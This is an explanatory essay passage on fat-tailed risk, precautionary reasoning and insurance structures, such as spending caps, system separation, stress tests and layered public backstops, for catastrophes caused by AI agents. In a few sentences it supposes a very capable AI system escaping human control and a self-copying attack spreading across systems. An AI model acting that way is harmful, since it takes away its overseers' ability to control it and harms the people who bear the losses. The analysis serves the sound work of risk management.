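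Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. He and his critics are closer on those ideas than the argument over infinite expected losses suggests, because they agree that any realistic bound makes the expected loss finite. Anyone who reports an expected loss from an AI catastrophe should therefore state the bound and show how the estimate changes with it.

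### The precautionary argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes giving up cost-benefit analysis for actions that might cause ruin. Anyone proposing such an action would first have to show with near-certainty that it is safe, and no expected benefit could make up for the lack of such proof.

Taleb and colleagues limit this rule to harm that is irreversible and total, as when a species dies out, and that can spread through a whole system. A fat tail alone isn't enough for the rule to apply. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power after a careful weighing of costs and benefits, because an accident would do mainly local harm. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and cover much of the world's farmland.

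Taleb and colleagues give three arguments for the rule. First, people who take a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will probably survive, but taking it 10,000 times gives them a 63% chance of ruin, and taking it forever makes ruin practically certain. Second, ruin destroys the whole future, so they treat the loss as infinite. Third, nobody can learn from the first case of ruin, because by then it is too late.

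The first part assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If a yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 10% every year, the total risk over all future years is below 1 in 1,000. The second part has the weakness that Nordhaus found in Weitzman's utility function. It also gives no way to choose between options when all of them carry some chance of ruin, because each then has an infinite expected loss.

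The benefits people forgo by rejecting a technology may have a fat tail too. Trout and colleagues warn that failing to develop artificial general intelligence would mean giving up large benefits, and they list faster drug development among the possible benefits of AI. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin but cuts the chance of ruin from other causes, such as pandemics, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. Adopting it lowers the total risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, so someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would adopt it. A rule based only on the technology's own risk would forbid it.

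Taleb and colleagues reject a similar argument about famine and genetically modified crops. They compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and say that better farming policy could reduce hunger without the risk. This is a good answer when a safer alternative exists. They also warn that measures against one threat can create new systemic risks, and they prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a remedy. But when a supposed remedy is also a threat, as AI might be, someone still has to compare the risk it creates with the risk it is meant to reduce.

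A second objection is that a risk nobody can estimate may still be small. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a model should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty widens the distribution and makes ruin more likely. The average over two exponents shows how this can happen, but it can't exceed the probability under the fattest tail the analyst considers, 1 in 775 here. Doubt can also lower an estimate. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the mechanism behind a feared disaster exists, her estimate should be half what it would be if she were sure it existed.

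The rule also needs a plausibility threshold, or people could ban anything by inventing a way it could end the world. Critics have asked whether we should act as if the Loch Ness monster exists, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues answer that the monster could harm only people at Loch Ness. That answer doesn't cover an invented threat to everyone, such as a typeface that will destroy civilisation.

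The paper gives a better answer elsewhere. The Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so actions that resemble those are safe. A threat has to involve something new and a route by which harm could spread. This rules out the typeface as a threat, but it doesn't determine how strong the evidence for such a route must be. Weitzman criticised the usual practice of ignoring risks below some small probability, because the cutoffs are arbitrary.

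Genetically modified crops show how much depends on this judgement. Weitzman and Taleb both take fat tails seriously, but they disagree about the biology. Weitzman thought the crops much less dangerous than climate change, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few artificial ones are likely to outcompete wild plants. Taleb and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that natural mutations start small and face generations of selection before they spread, whereas farmers plant an engineered crop across whole countries at once.

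Taleb and colleagues do not discuss AI. Their two conditions would exclude wrong answers to individual users and fraud at a single company. A self-copying attack could spread widely, but people could repair the damage from most such attacks. Losing control of a very capable system might meet both conditions if the arguments that it could happen are sound, but the precautionary rule gives no way to judge those arguments.

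### Measures that need no tail probability

Some precautions are worth taking for almost any plausible α. Deciding whether to take one still requires some estimates, but these are usually easier to make than an estimate of the tail.

| Measure | What it changes | What the analyst must still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on exposure | The largest possible single loss | Whether the cap will hold, and how many capped losses could occur together |
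| Separation of systems | How many systems one failure can reach | Hidden connections and shared defects |
| Stress test at a stated loss | Nothing in the distribution, only how well people are prepared | How much of such a loss each firm would bear |
| Faster detection | α for harms that grow exponentially, and the scale of many others | Growth rates, and the delay in the slowest cases |
| Insurance limits, pools and backstops | Who pays for each part of a loss | Frequency, and the cost of each part |

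Suppose the insurer caps her payment on each loss at a fixed amount. The next table gives her average payment per loss, in millions of dollars, for her best estimate of α from thirty exceedances and for both ends of the interval.

| Limit | α = 0.963 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| $100 million | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| $1 billion | 8.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| None | infinite | 3.0 | 2.0 |

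With a limit of $10 million, the highest average payout is less than twice the lowest, so the insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing much about α. The limit protects only the insurer, because customers bear any loss above it. A cap on what an AI agent can spend or delete reduces the harm itself.

Separating systems can limit harm that spreads. If a company divides its agents into isolated groups of 100, a cascade that starts in one group can affect at most 100 agents, however many further failures each failure causes. Taleb and colleagues recommend such barriers, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers help develop "circuit-breakers" for networks of AI agents. Barriers don't help if every group runs the same defective model. Taleb and colleagues also favour spreading exposure equally over many sources of risk instead of relying on estimates of which is safest. An insurer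 that did this with three model providers could still lose a third of its portfolio to one defect.

In a stress test, the insurer assumes a loss of a stated size and works out whether she could pay it. She doesn't need to know how likely the loss is, although her choice of size reflects some view about what is plausible. She can apply Nordhaus's check by repeating the test at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. If the same precautions are best each time, she can adopt them without settling the argument about the tail.

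Insurers would first have to find out what they have promised to cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. They want regulators and the insurance market Lloyd's to commission AI disaster scenarios and to track this exposure across the market. They note that after the terrorist attacks of 2001, insurers suddenly excluded terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loan agreements, so flights and construction projects stopped.

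Faster detection is the only measure in the table that can raise α directly. The company has to measure its slowest response times as well as its average, as the earlier example of the doubling fraud showed.

### Who pays for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could absorb AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. For larger ones, they propose that different institutions pay for successive layers of the loss. Their main model is the American system for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs losses beyond that.

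Suppose AI disasters that cost more than $100 million follow a Pareto distribution, and a tower with these amounts covers them. The expected cost of each layer per disaster would be:

| Layer | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, first $500 million | $211 million | $249 million |
| Industry pool, next $13 billion | $72 million | $239 million |
| State, everything above | $17 million | $612 million |

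The insurers' expected cost hardly depends on α, which explains why they may agree to offer coverage as part of a tower. The state's expected cost is 36 times higher at α = 1.1 than at 1.5, and infinite at α = 1 if losses have no ceiling. The tower therefore moves the cost that nobody can estimate onto taxpayers. Trout and colleagues argue that taxpayers already bear this risk, because a government can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it committed to help in advance, it could demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return. They acknowledge that a backstop can encourage carelessness, and cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme has done so.

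For the middle layer, they suggest a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI developers would own together. Its members would pay for each other's disasters, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety practices and fund shared research. That could make disasters rarer or smaller as well as spread their cost. But there are only a few leading developers, and one flaw common to their models could produce claims against all of them at once.

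Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who pay the full sum in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. They supply only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber insurance market, partly because investors demand a high return. Some economists hope to infer investors' estimates of AI's tail risks from bond prices. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because investors know much less about the models than the developers do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

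None of these arrangements could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout and colleagues accept this but suggest that insuring smaller disasters with related causes might still help, because insurers who expect to pay for a loss of control that costs $1 billion have a reason to demand safeguards against it.
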